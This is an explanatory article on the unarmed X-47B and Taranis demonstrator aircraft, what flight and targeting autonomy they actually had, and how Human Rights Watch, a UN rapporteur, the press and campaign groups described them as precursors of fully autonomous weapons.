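# The X-47B and Taranis as precursors in the autonomous weapons debate

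## What were the X-47B and Taranis, and what could they do without a human?

The X-47B and Taranis were experimental jets with no cockpit. Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, built two X-47Bs for the US Navy, which wanted to know whether a pilotless aircraft could operate from an aircraft carrier. In Britain, BAE Systems led the group of firms that built Taranis, a stealthy aircraft about the size of a Hawk training jet, for the Ministry of Defence. Both types flew unarmed in the early and mid 2010s. They are known outside aviation history because, from 2012 on, campaigners against autonomous weapons cited them as forerunners of machines that would choose whom to attack.

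Both were *demonstrators*, which is to say that their owners wanted them to prove a technology and never meant to put them into service. They were also *uncrewed combat aircraft*: aircraft with no one aboard that their designers intend for attack, or as a step toward one that can attack. (Officials usually write UCAV, for unmanned combat air vehicle. Newspapers write drone.)

The word "autonomous" causes confusion because it covers two different abilities. *Flight autonomy* is the ability to take off, navigate, refuel or land without a human steering. *Targeting autonomy* is the ability to find, select or attack targets without a human doing so. An aircraft can have plenty of flight autonomy and no targeting autonomy, like an airliner on autopilot, while a robotic sentry gun fixed to a border post can be the reverse. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey of the field,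 *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), covers mobility and targeting under separate headings. People were also drawing this distinction at the time. *Robotic Planes* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, raised the question of whether a plane that flies itself counts as a robotic weapon if a human still makes the targeting decisions.

Three terms describe a human's role in a weapon's attacks. With a human *in the loop*, a person must order each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can attack on its own but a person can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, no person takes part in the attack. When Human Rights Watch (2012) launched its report *Losing Humanity*, it described *fully autonomous weapons* as ones that would "choose and fire on targets without human intervention". The report's definition also includes weapons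 whose human supervision is too limited to matter. The organisation called an existing or planned system a *precursor* if it saw the system as a step toward such weapons. A *loitering munition* is a flying weapon that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are easy to misread because people use them to describe both flying and killing. Popular Science's *I Am Warplane* (2012) called the X-47B a "man-on-the-loop system", meaning only that the aircraft handled its own moment-to-moment flying. The Los Angeles Times' *New drone has no pilot anywhere, so who's accountable?* (2012) quoted a US Air Force plan in which humans would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and the passage then turned directly to lethal decisions. Anyone who read both could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the Navy was flying a robot that attacks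 unless somebody stops it.

### The X-47B

The X-47B began in a programme intended for combat. The Smithsonian curator Roger Connor traces it to 1997, when the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to develop an uncrewed jet for heavily defended airspace. The Navy began a parallel project with DARPA in 2000 for a carrier aircraft that could demonstrate reconnaissance and attack, and DARPA began merging the two in December 2002. The joint programme's aims included knocking out enemy air defences and precision strike, according to DefenceTalk's *Northrop Grumman to Continue Work on X-47B J-UCAS Program*. Connor says one of Boeing's two X-45As, which came from the Air Force project, was the first drone to fire a weapon autonomously in a test.

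The joint programme ended in 2006. A Pentagon defence review had directed Air Force money toward a long-range strike aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UCAS—Navy Style*, and Connor adds that the service was by then busy absorbing the armed drones it already had. The Navy continued with a much narrower aim, which was to test whether such an aircraft could land on a ship. In August 2007 it gave Northrop Grumman a $635.8 million contract for two aircraft. Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) wrote in its announcement, *Northrop-Grumman selected for Navy UCAS demo*, that the "air vehicle will not carry weapons." By January 2012 the estimated cost had grown to $813 million, the Los Angeles Times reported. Connor puts development costs at nearly $1.5 billion by 2015.

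The first X-47B flew on 4 February 2011 from Edwards Air Force Base in California, circling the base at 5,000 feet for 29 minutes. It had a 62-foot wingspan, no tail, and the same engine that powers some F-15 and F-16 fighters. The early flights went so smoothly that the team finished this stage in 16 flights instead of the planned 49, according to Aviation Week's *X-47B*.

A mission operator gave the X-47B orders by keyboard and mouse, such as to go to a point on the map, and the onboard computer flew the aircraft. Popular Science's *What The X-47B Reveals About The Future Of Autonomous Flight* (2013) said that the aircraft made only decisions its operators had programmed beforehand, and that they could always change its orders. Northrop's programme manager, Carl Johnson, had made a bolder claim to the Los Angeles Times the year before. He said the X-47B would know what weapons it was carrying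 and whether a threat was nearby, and would "do its own math and decide what it should do next." The test results fit the Popular Science account better. In the tests the Navy reported, the aircraft very precisely followed rules written in advance, and nothing matched Johnson's claim about weapons and threats.

Landing on a carrier was the hard part, because human pilots rely on coloured lights and spoken instructions from a landing signal officer, an experienced pilot at the edge of the deck who can order an aircraft to abandon its approach and go round again (a "wave-off"). The X-47B could neither see the lights nor understand the voice. Engineers therefore reduced the carrier operations manual, which ran to more than a hundred pages, to 53 critical commands, and built screens and switches that sent them as data. They first tested the system on an ordinary F/A-18 fighter with a pilot aboard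 as a precaution. In July 2011 that jet made six full landings on USS Eisenhower, and according to Popular Science the pilot never touched the stick. NAVAIR's *Navy UCAS achieves milestone aboard Eisenhower* reports that the aircraft, ship's controllers and mission operator shared one digital network, and that the operator worked from one of the ship's ready rooms.

To land, the X-47B flew toward the ship on its preprogrammed mission. Ship and aircraft both carried a precise form of GPS and exchanged data a hundred times a second, so the flight computer could steer by its position relative to the deck, which was rolling and moving away. A little over a mile out, the landing signal officer took over responsibility for the approach. For *Talking to No One*, Tucker (2013) interviewed Lieutenant Commander James Reynolds, who did this job. The mission operator announced the approach over the radio,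 as a pilot would, and Reynolds acknowledged it and pressed a switch to send what he called "the digital consent" to land. If no signal arrived, the aircraft would wave itself off at 200 feet above the water and come round again. During the last three and a half seconds, the system blocked every automatic wave-off, including those from the aircraft's own computers, and only Reynolds could still call off the landing. The aircraft's hook then caught a wire, which stopped it from about 145 knots in less than 350 feet.

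The X-47B needed a person's permission to land and a person to park it. In IEEE Spectrum's *X47B Will Do It All With a Mouse Click*, a Northrop vice president had promised that one click would start the engines and another would set the plane taxiing. In practice, the X-47B could not recognize the deck crew's hand signals, so an operator steered it around the ship with an arm-mounted control unit.

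The X-47B had instructions for losing its radio link. If the link failed on approach, the aircraft would fly past the ship and loop back for another try. If the link never returned, the aircraft would look for somewhere to land ashore or, at worst, ditch in the sea. This is the one situation in which an X-47B would have been truly on its own. Jay Friess, in *Carrier Drone Ramping Up*, quoted the Navy's programme manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, as saying in early 2012 that the Navy would not deliberately test lost communications in the air.

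The sea trials took place in May and July 2013 aboard USS George H.W. Bush. NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* lists sixteen approaches: nine touch-and-goes, in which the wheels meet the deck and the aircraft takes off again, five planned wave-offs, and two arrested landings, both on 10 July. This total must exclude the two landing attempts that failed, since the listed figures already add up to sixteen. On the afternoon of 10 July, the aircraft was four miles out on its third landing attempt when one of its three onboard computers failed. Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) explains that the computers constantly monitored one another. When the two healthy ones detected the fault, the aircraft pulled up without a human command and waited for instructions. The test team then sent it to an airfield at Wallops Island, on the Virginia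 coast. Five days later, a technical problem stopped the other aircraft's attempt. Two of the four landing attempts therefore succeeded, though the programme required only one landing. The 10 July abort is arguably better evidence of flight autonomy than the landings were, since nobody had planned it.

The Navy took the X-47B back to sea in late 2013 and again in August 2014, when the aircraft took turns with crewed jets in the landing pattern of USS Theodore Roosevelt. The last planned test was aerial refuelling. On 22 April 2015, an X-47B used GPS to approach a tanker aircraft over Chesapeake Bay. A camera system then tracked the basket trailing from the tanker's hose, the nearest thing to a target in the X-47B's record, and guided the aircraft's fuel probe into it. Aviation Week reports that the two aircraft stayed connected for more than eleven minutes while the tanker transferred over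 4,000 pounds of fuel. NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* calls this the first autonomous aerial refuelling of an uncrewed aircraft.

The X-47B had two weapons bays with a design load of 4,500 pounds, according to the maker's data sheet, Northrop Grumman's *X-47B UCAS* (2015). Empty bomb bays on a self-flying jet understandably made people nervous. According to Popular Science, the Navy wanted the aircraft to handle like a future armed one, so it needed the same shape and weight. The bays only ever held ballast and test instruments. Engdahl ruled out arming it more than once. "There is no plan to weaponize the aircraft," he said in Washington in August 2013, as reported in Military.com's *Navy: X-47B Drone Won’t Be a Killer* (2013). He had earlier gone further, telling Friess, "No mission systems work or weaponization work will be done on this program." Mission systems are the sensors and software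 an aircraft uses to do its job once it arrives, such as finding things on the ground. Leaving them out matters more than leaving out bombs, because bombs can be added to an aircraft fairly late in its development, but a programme without mission systems cannot test targeting autonomy, with or without a human in the loop. Connor confirms that the X-47B went through no weapons or surveillance tests before it retired.

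### Taranis

The British trials did include a search for targets, so Taranis is the more interesting aircraft to people worried about autonomous weapons. It is also much harder to describe, because the Ministry of Defence has kept most of the results secret.

The UK Ministry of Defence and its industrial partners launched the Taranis project on 7 December 2006 with a joint budget of £124 million. *Smiths Aerospace teams with BAE Systems* (2006), a press release from Smiths Group, one of the suppliers, described a planned demonstrator "based around a fully autonomous intelligent system". The project would also test the potential to carry ground-attack weapons, according to The Engineer's *Taranis to thunder into the skies*. The partners unveiled the finished aircraft in Lancashire in July 2010. The ministry's announcement, *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view*, still described a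 future autonomous stealth aircraft that could strike on another continent, but added that any such system in service would "at all times be under the control of highly trained military crews".

Taranis first flew on 10 August 2013, for fifteen minutes, after the partners had aimed for 2010 and then 2011. The public learned of the flight trials that October, when FlightGlobal reported that the UK Ministry of Defence had mentioned them in written evidence to a parliamentary committee. The ministry's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* gave the date the following February and put the cost at £185 million. The trials took place at Woomera, a huge test range in South Australia. BAE's engineering director, Chris Garside, still had no permission to say where they were held when he briefed reporters at the Farnborough air show in July 2014, according to *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV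 Demonstrator* (2014) in the trade publication Aviation International News.

The best public account of what Taranis could do by itself comes from a 2016 talk by three senior BAE staff to the Royal Aeronautical Society, reported in AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described*. The aircraft had three flight modes. *Automatic* mode worked like an ordinary autopilot. Taranis followed a series of waypoints, each with instructions such as speed, height and when to lower the wheels. The second test flight used 47 of them. *Manual* mode was a backup for bringing the aircraft home if something went wrong. Nobody ever needed it, though the test pilots switched it on for 90 seconds to check that the aircraft behaved as it had in the simulator. *Autonomous* mode ran between two specified waypoints, and the flight test manager, Jon Wiggall, said the aircraft "thinks for itself" between them.

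Suppose the test team wants Taranis to look for military vehicles. Before the flight, they mark out a box of airspace and specify what a target must look like. Taranis flies to the edge of the box in automatic mode, crosses the entry waypoint and switches to autonomous mode. Inside the box, it works out its own route while its sensor searches for anything that fits the description. At some point the team inserts a simulated "pop-up" threat, such as a surface-to-air missile site, to see whether the aircraft will steer around it. When the sensor picks up an object that meets the criteria, Taranis transmits an image to the ground station, where the mission commander reviews it. Taranis sets up an attack profile, meaning the path and manoeuvres for the strike, only if the commander approves. It then flies the simulated attack, assesses the damage, and attacks again if the situation requires it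 and the commander authorises it. Afterwards it leaves the area, lands automatically and taxis in.

In this scheme a human decides whether to attack, and the computer does nearly everything else, including pointing out what there is to attack. (The human was not short of company. The ground station held a commander, a pilot, two operators, a flight test engineer, a range safety officer and five specialists, and BAE's chief test pilot called it "crowded".)

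In reply to a Freedom of Information request made in November 2014, the UK Ministry of Defence (2014) said that the Taranis trials, in flight and in the laboratory, had tested "automatic detection of potential targets" but not autonomous selection or engagement, which "would contravene MOD policy". This is broadly consistent with BAE's account if "detection" covers everything up to sending the picture and "selection" begins when the commander approves the target. But the boundary is somewhat unclear. Software that searches an area of airspace and flags some objects and not others has already done some filtering, and the commander was presumably choosing among the objects it had flagged. On the definition of targeting autonomy given earlier, Taranis could find targets by itself, within criteria that people had set, but could not attack them by itself.

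All of Taranis's attacks were simulated. Garside's list of the steps in the second round of trials, flown in the winter of 2013–14, includes a "simulated attack" followed by a damage assessment, which must therefore have been an exercise too. He refused to discuss arming Taranis, but AIN understood that the British programme had no plans to drop a weapon. The managers of Neuron, a similar European demonstrator, said openly that it would release a weapon in its next round of tests. Neither of AIN's articles makes clear whether the objects that Taranis detected were real vehicles parked in the Australian desert or data fed into the system.

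Much more remains classified. Garside would not give the number of flights or the hours flown, and described the programme's overall objectives and achievements as secret. BAE's speakers in 2016 did not say how often the sensor and its software identified the right object, which would be the most useful figure for judging how far such a system could be trusted with less supervision. They were also not authorised to discuss the third round of trials, which ended in August 2015. The ministry's letter dates from December 2014, so it does not cover them. The policy it cites presumably still applied, but what Taranis did in that last known round of flights is not public.

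## How did Human Rights Watch and later campaigners describe the two aircraft?

Outsiders knew even less about Taranis when the warnings about it began in July 2010, the month it was unveiled and three years before its first flight. The roboticist Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield told New Scientist that month that he was alarmed by the launch material, in which BAE and the ministry presented a "fully autonomous intelligent system" suited to "deep missions". Sharkey explained that a deep mission is military jargon for one beyond the reach of a remote pilot. The Journal concluded in *Britain unveils drone fighter plane prototype* that the aircraft might decide for itself what counted as a target.

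Sharkey said "we need to know" whether such planes would choose their own targets, and added that they would certainly lack the intelligence to tell civilians from combatants. It was a fair question, since Taranis's suppliers had been using the words "fully autonomous" since 2006. But an aircraft that is out of radio contact doesn't necessarily choose its own targets. A cruise missile is also beyond a pilot's control, and it flies to a target that somebody picked before launch. The day after the unveiling, the Washington Examiner's *Always Trust Skynet!* called Sharkey's scenario "pretty improbable". Landmine Action UK, a British campaign group, told reporters that the attack technology in autonomous "war robots" was as indiscriminate as landmines. Taranis had not yet flown, so nobody had evidence either way.

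In the January 2012 Los Angeles Times article on accountability, W.J. Hennigan called the X-47B a "paradigm shift in warfare" that could bring an era when "death and destruction can be dealt by machines operating semi-independently." In the same article, Sharkey asked who would answer for a robot's killings: the commander who used it, the politician who authorised it, the officials who bought it or the company that built it. Hennigan added that the Navy had no plans to arm the X-47B, that the US military had no near-term plan to let any autonomous aircraft kill, and that lethal autonomous drones might be a decade or more from service.

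The best argument in the article came from Peter W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, a book on military robots. Singer said that automated targeting systems were already under development, but that the military would have to prove autonomous aircraft could manage simpler jobs, such as refuelling and reconnaissance, before it could send them to seek and destroy. The X-47B was one of the programmes meant to prove this. This is the whole case for calling the X-47B a precursor, and it is more careful than most later versions because in it the X-47B was developing only one of the two technologies that would have to be combined.

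Singer's argument was repeated less widely than the claim of a paradigm shift. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts formed in 2009 to promote limits on such weapons, reposted the article's opening on its website. ICRAC's *US Navy Developing Pilotless Drones* stops after four paragraphs, so anyone who read only this extract saw the phrase "heavily armed aircraft screaming through the skies" but did not learn that the Navy had no plans to arm the X-47B.

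### *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2012) called it the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. Its first chapter surveys existing weapons with some autonomy, starting with automatic defence guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which shoots down missiles heading for a ship. The chapter covers the X-47B and Taranis later, under the heading "Other Precursors", alongside border sentry robots and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars.

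This order reflects what Human Rights Watch thought would happen if each kind of machine became fully autonomous, not how much each could already do alone. Once a sailor has switched it on, a Phalanx finds and fires at targets by itself, whereas neither jet was armed. But a defensive gun stays on its ship and shoots mostly at missiles, while a combat aircraft can travel far to attack people, so the organisation thought the aircraft would put civilians in more danger and be harder to control.

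Human Rights Watch wrote that the X-47B would take off from a carrier, land on one and refuel on its own. It cited a Northrop Grumman fact sheet, which supports everything it said about flight. For what the aircraft meant for war, it relied on the Los Angeles Times and quoted the "paradigm shift" passage, so the part about death and destruction rests on a journalist's forecast.

Human Rights Watch had less evidence on Taranis, partly because less was available. The aircraft still had not flown, and BAE had postponed the first flight again earlier that year, as Drone Wars UK's *Wither Telemos?* recorded. Human Rights Watch therefore relied on the launch publicity, including the line about striking targets in another continent, and on an air chief marshal's reply to a question about whether Taranis would one day choose its own targets. He said only that this was a sensitive area that was getting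 a lot of attention. Human Rights Watch took him to be leaving the possibility open, which was right in that he had not ruled it out. But officers decline to answer questions for many reasons, so his reply is poor evidence of what anyone intended to build.

Much of this came from the manufacturers. Companies that want to sell an advanced aircraft have a strong incentive to stress how much it can do without a pilot. Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons also have reason to believe these claims, because they strengthen the case for a ban.

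Human Rights Watch included the important caveats. It said that both aircraft were unarmed prototypes, that humans would keep the decision to use force, and that the precursors were "not, at least yet, fully autonomous". It also reported the UK Ministry of Defence's promise that trained crews would stay in control of any such system in service. In a photo caption published the same month, Human Rights Watch (2012) repeated that the ministry meant to keep humans in the loop. It then said, in some of its strongest language about either aircraft, that Taranis "exemplifies the move toward increased autonomy".

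Human Rights Watch muddled one of the caveats, however, by placing humans *on* the loop for the X-47B and *in* the loop for Taranis. This confused supervising an aircraft's flying with supervising its attacks, and it made the X-47B sound like the more independent weapon, although it was Taranis that later searched for targets.

The argument from two unarmed prototypes to a ban went roughly as follows. Armed forces were building machines that did more and more by themselves, and their planning documents showed that they wanted to go further. This would eventually lead to weapons that killed without a human decision. Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help to restrain the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone responsible would weaken the law's power to deter. Because governments would be reluctant to give up weapons they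 had already paid for, they should ban them in advance.

The aircraft support only the first part of this argument. Human Rights Watch cited them to show where the technology was heading and never called for a ban on them. The day after the report came out, it explained that its proposal didn't cover even armed drones, because a human selects the target and decides when to fire. By that test, the proposal didn't cover the X-47B or Taranis either. The argument therefore doesn't depend on either aircraft being a killer robot, and Human Rights Watch had already more or less said that neither was. The argument would be weaker if progress in autonomous flight turned out to have little to do with progress in choosing targets.

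Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots*, published on the day of the release, criticized Human Rights Watch for treating complicated terminology as straightforward. It argued that "fully autonomous" weapons are hard to regulate without settling how autonomous a weapon must be to qualify. The magazine illustrated the piece with a photograph of the X-47B because no photographs of fully autonomous weapons were available.

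### The United Nations and the press

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, launched in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. In the same month, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, included a short entry on each aircraft in paragraph 45 of his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). Heyns was not a campaigner, and he asked for less than the campaign did. He called for national moratoria, or pauses, while governments worked out a policy.

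In the entries themselves, Heyns wrote that the Navy had commissioned the X-47B prototype to demonstrate autonomous navigation and autonomous launch and landing on carriers. He wrote that the Taranis prototype could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, but "can only engage with a target when authorized by mission command", and that it could defend itself against enemy aircraft. He cited the makers' web pages. Read alone, the two entries correctly indicate that the X-47B was for demonstrating flight and that Taranis was partly for finding targets.

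Heyns first said that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, and then included both aircraft in a list of systems "with various degrees of autonomy and lethality" that were "currently in use". The Phalanx and the Harpy belong on such a list. Taranis, however, would not fly for another four months, so its ability to find enemies was still only a manufacturer's promise. The X-47B was already flying, but it had not yet taken off from a carrier or landed on one, and it had no lethal capability.

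Earlier in the report, Heyns made a better argument for taking unarmed aircraft seriously. Governments said they did not intend to use autonomous weapons, but he wrote that armed forces had first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and had ruled out attacking with them until the advantage became too tempting. He cited a web page about First World War fighter planes, which is weak evidence for a claim about how governments behave. The history of the Predator does support him on drones, since it began as a reconnaissance aircraft and later fired missiles. Heyns also pointed out that robotic technology advances in small increments and that the same machine can often do peaceful or lethal work, which makes it hard to say when people should object.

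On 17 June 2013, about ten weeks after Heyns's carefully worded description of Taranis, the Labour MP Nia Griffith opened a House of Commons debate on lethal autonomous robots. Hansard (2013), the official record of Parliament, shows that she followed his description closely. She said Taranis could search for, identify and locate enemies autonomously, and could defend itself against enemy aircraft "without human intervention", a phrase that was not in Heyns's entry. She left out the requirement that mission command authorise any attack, which separated Taranis from the weapons she was warning about. She then told the House that lethal autonomous robots were "a real possibility for our time". There is no reason to think that she meant to mislead anyone.

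The Irish republican newspaper An Phoblacht soon made much stronger claims. *Killer robots* (5 August 2013), its unsigned article about Sharkey and the campaign, said that Britain and the United States had developed and tested intercontinental jets which "can seek out and destroy targets at will with absolutely no human input". A box beside the text named the jets as the X-47B and Taranis, aircraft "which select and destroy their targets".

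This was false. Taranis first flew five days later, and the X-47B had just spent the summer in trials of landing on a ship. "Intercontinental" looks like a garbled version of the ministry's hope that a future aircraft might strike in another continent. The article also quoted Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who wanted action before killer robots "cross the line from science fiction to feasibility". That conflicts with the claim that two air arms had already tested them. Sharkey's quoted remarks do not include the claim about the jets, which was the newspaper's own and not a statement by the campaign.

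Sharkey discussed both aircraft with the American broadcaster PBS in August 2015, a week after thousands of AI researchers and others had signed an open letter calling for a ban. Hall (2015), in *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger*, listed Taranis and the X-47B with landmines, the Phalanx, a South Korean sentry gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. The headline did not fit either aircraft, because the X-47B was unarmed and Hall's own text said that a human must trigger Taranis to fire.

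Only a few words in that entry are Sharkey's. He explained that with an ordinary drone, a pilot and a sensor operator sit at screens and select the targets, and he called the X-47B "something Batman would fly". Hall, not Sharkey, claimed that the X-47B could carry out missions with "zero human involvement", which leaves out the mission operator and the officer who had to consent to each carrier landing. Hall did note that both aircraft were only prototypes and that the X-47B was on its way to a museum.

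Nearly all of this coverage quotes Sharkey. He was the critic in New Scientist in 2010, in the Los Angeles Times in 2012, in An Phoblacht in 2013 and on PBS in 2015. He was well qualified to comment, but four articles quoting the same expert are weaker evidence of general alarm than they look.

### British campaigners and Taranis

British campaign groups had a narrower interest in whether their own government meant what it said about human control, and they used Taranis to raise the question. Article 36, a London group that helped to found the campaign, had called for a ban in March 2012, before *Losing Humanity* appeared. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) mentions Taranis only briefly, as one of two BAE aircraft with more autonomy "in their flight and operation" than the remotely piloted drones Britain was then using. Most of the paper is about a Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described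 an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire by itself.

Article 36 also proposed "meaningful human control" over each attack, which demands more than having a human somewhere in the process. The operator would need to know enough about the target area and about why the system had suggested a particular object, and would have to take a positive action to start the attack. The people responsible would have to answer for the result. This standard is more useful for assessing Taranis than asking whether it was "autonomous". The commander in the Taranis trials had to approve each simulated attack. It is harder to tell whether the commander learned enough from one picture from the aircraft, and a promise to keep a human in the loop does not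 settle that.

Three years later Article 36 was less precise. In the summary of its April 2016 paper, *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it stated that Taranis had been "testing autonomous capabilities including target location and engagement", and that this cast doubt on Britain's assurances. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its reply of December 2014, had confirmed automatic detection but ruled out autonomous engagement. "Location" was therefore accurate, but "engagement" is defensible only in the sense that Taranis flew its simulated attacks by itself after the commander had approved them, and the summary does not mention the commander. This statement departs further from the public record than any of the campaign groups' other statements of their own about the two aircraft.

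Drone Wars UK, a small group that campaigns against armed drones, was more cautious. In *Off the Leash*, Burt (2018) called Taranis "an advanced prototype autonomous stealth drone" and placed it on a chart of weapons arranged by how little human control they need. The chart starts with an assault rifle, followed by the Hellfire missile as a remotely controlled system and the Phalanx as an automated one. Burt wrote "Taranis drone?" under "autonomous system", rightly marking the classification as uncertain. He left a space beyond it for highly intelligent weapons that nobody had yet designed.

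Burt's main argument applied however Taranis was classified. He distinguished a drone's critical functions, finding and attacking a target, from its non-critical ones, flying and navigation. He expected autonomous weapons to emerge as people combined existing parts. For example, an engineer might add new software to a remotely piloted drone or put highly automated munitions on a previously unarmed aircraft. On this view, a demonstrator matters because of the components it proves, even if no one builds a successor. Burt also warned that a demonstrator that performs well in trials may fail in bad weather, in cluttered surroundings or against an enemy trying to confuse it.

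### Newer examples

By the end of the 2010s the campaign could cite other machines. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, produced an undated booklet for Stop Killer Robots with a timeline running to 2018. It shows four precursors, none of them the X-47B or Taranis: the South Korean sentry gun, the Harpy, an uncrewed American submarine-hunting ship, and Neuron, the European demonstrator that resembled Taranis.

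The booklet also makes a distinction that would have been helpful in 2012. On whether all autonomy in weapon systems is a problem, PAX wrote that "autonomous take-off and landing, navigation and refuelling are not problematic." Those functions are very nearly everything the X-47B did. PAX objected only to autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, so by the campaign's later account, none of the abilities that had made the X-47B famous was a problem.

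The campaign's examples have since moved even further from experimental jets. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) names neither aircraft. The coalition has widened its work from autonomous weapons to include AI systems that help people choose targets, and the report refers to Lavender and Habsora, two such programs that Israel's military has reportedly used in Gaza. Human Rights Watch presented a new report with the Harvard clinic at a campaign event in New York in May 2025, where the speakers discussed biometric surveillance and predictive software.

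Campaigners also have less need to cite prototypes now. In June 2026 New Scientist, where Sharkey had asked his question about Taranis in 2010, reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry had described a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

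## Did the programmes justify calling them steps toward fully autonomous weapons?

The answer depends on what "precursor" means, and campaigners used the word loosely. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), it covers border sentries, a loitering munition and a research project on swarms of small drones. Human Rights Watch's *杀手机器人*, a Chinese-language page whose title means "killer robots", gives armed drones as its example of a precursor, although a person decides on every shot they fire. The word is easy to defend when used this broadly, but it conveys little about any particular aircraft.

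Calling an aircraft a precursor might mean that it already had some targeting autonomy, that a fully autonomous weapon would need the same technology, or that the people behind the aircraft intended to end up with such a weapon. It might also mean only that the aircraft made such a weapon more likely, whatever anyone intended. Each claim needs different evidence, and nearly all of them are better supported for Taranis than for the X-47B.

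### What the aircraft could already do

The X-47B had no targeting autonomy. It was unarmed, and the Navy had left out the mission systems it would have needed to find targets. Human Rights Watch nevertheless wrote that humans "remain on the loop for the time being", although by its own definition that phrase refers to attacks. It cited a Northrop Grumman fact sheet on how little the operator has to do in flight. The fact sheet was accurate, but an aircraft that can't select a target doesn't belong in any of the three loop categories.

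Human Rights Watch also wrote that the systems on its list, as then designed, "would all have the capability to target humans". The South Korean and Israeli sentry guns plainly could, but the Harpy looks for radars, and the first purpose of the swarm project was to gather intelligence. For the X-47B, the evidence was two empty weapons bays and a remark on the BBC, which Human Rights Watch traced to a US congressman, that the aircraft was for eventual "combat purposes". It was more careful about Taranis a few paragraphs later, writing that the aircraft would "presumably be designed to launch attacks against persons as well as materiel". The claim about all the systems would have been defensible as a forecast about armed successors, but Human Rights Watch stated it as a fact about existing designs.

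This mattered because one of the organisation's main legal arguments was that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians. That problem is smaller, but still present, for a machine that attacks only radars. Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the Harpy could not distinguish an air-defence radar from one that an enemy had put on a school.

The campaign's reading fits Taranis much better, because Taranis searched for targets and matched them against a description that people had written. Human Rights Watch had warned of weapons that could identify targets and travel around a battle zone by themselves, which fairly describes what Taranis did inside its box of airspace. Human Rights Watch was right about Taranis in 2012, but it had very little evidence, because BAE's staff gave these details only in 2016.

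The commander's approval still separated Taranis from a fully autonomous weapon, because the aircraft was designed not to attack without it. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode, by contrast, fires unless the sailor supervising it intervenes. If the Taranis commander had been distracted, the radio had failed or an enemy had jammed the signal, the aircraft would not have struck.

The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* distinguishes control over the rules that define a target from control over the decision to fire under those rules. In the Taranis trials, people wrote the target description and then approved each simulated attack, so they had both kinds of control. To turn Taranis into a fully autonomous weapon, its owners would have had to arm it and give up control over the decision to fire, but they could have continued to write the rules.

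Approval can also become worthless while still officially required. Human Rights Watch cited "automation bias", people's tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. It quoted Singer's point that the operator of C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx, has about half a second to overrule the machine. Nobody has reported that the Taranis commander had so little time, or approved every picture that came in. If a commander did approve everything, Taranis would come close to Human Rights Watch's wider definition of a fully autonomous weapon, which includes weapons with only token supervision.

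### Would a fully autonomous weapon need their technology?

Ten months before *Losing Humanity* was published, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked on the blog Duck of Minerva whether a self-flying plane was a robotic weapon at all. She also noticed that the press was treating greater autonomy in non-lethal machines as the start of a slippery slope.

Her question is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the X-47B as evidence of a step toward fully autonomous weapons. Weapons that kill without a further human decision are much older than computers. The Conversation gives the example of mines in the American Civil War, which had no flight autonomy. As Singer argued, carrier landings and refuelling make possible something narrower, a combat aircraft that can travel a long way, attack, and come back for more bombs. In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch was too quick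 to use the X-47B's carrier take-offs and landings to illustrate how rapidly technology was moving toward fully autonomous weapons, because the example did not include the technology that chooses targets.

Taranis combined flying and searching in one aircraft, but the technology for the difficult part, attacking by itself, may have come from elsewhere. *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a Ministry of Defence doctrine note that Article 36 later quoted, says that "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings. It lists as sources of relevant data Brimstone, a missile for destroying armoured vehicles, and ALARM, a missile for destroying radars. The ministry's examples of technology close to attacking by itself were therefore existing munitions, and it described Taranis as a way to bring together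 off-the-shelf automation, sensors and command systems in a stealthy aircraft.

The officials who called firing without human approval "only a small technical step" took back much of this claim in the next paragraph of the note. They wrote that such operations would in practice be a considerable technological challenge, and that testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive. Judging whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians would be especially difficult for a machine. Both passages can be true, because it is fairly easy to remove the request for human approval from software that already finds targets, but very hard to show that the software can be trusted without that approval.

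Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, was a forceful critic of *Losing Humanity*. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) called a ban premature because "No such weapons have even left the drawing board." He meant fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch also said did not yet exist.

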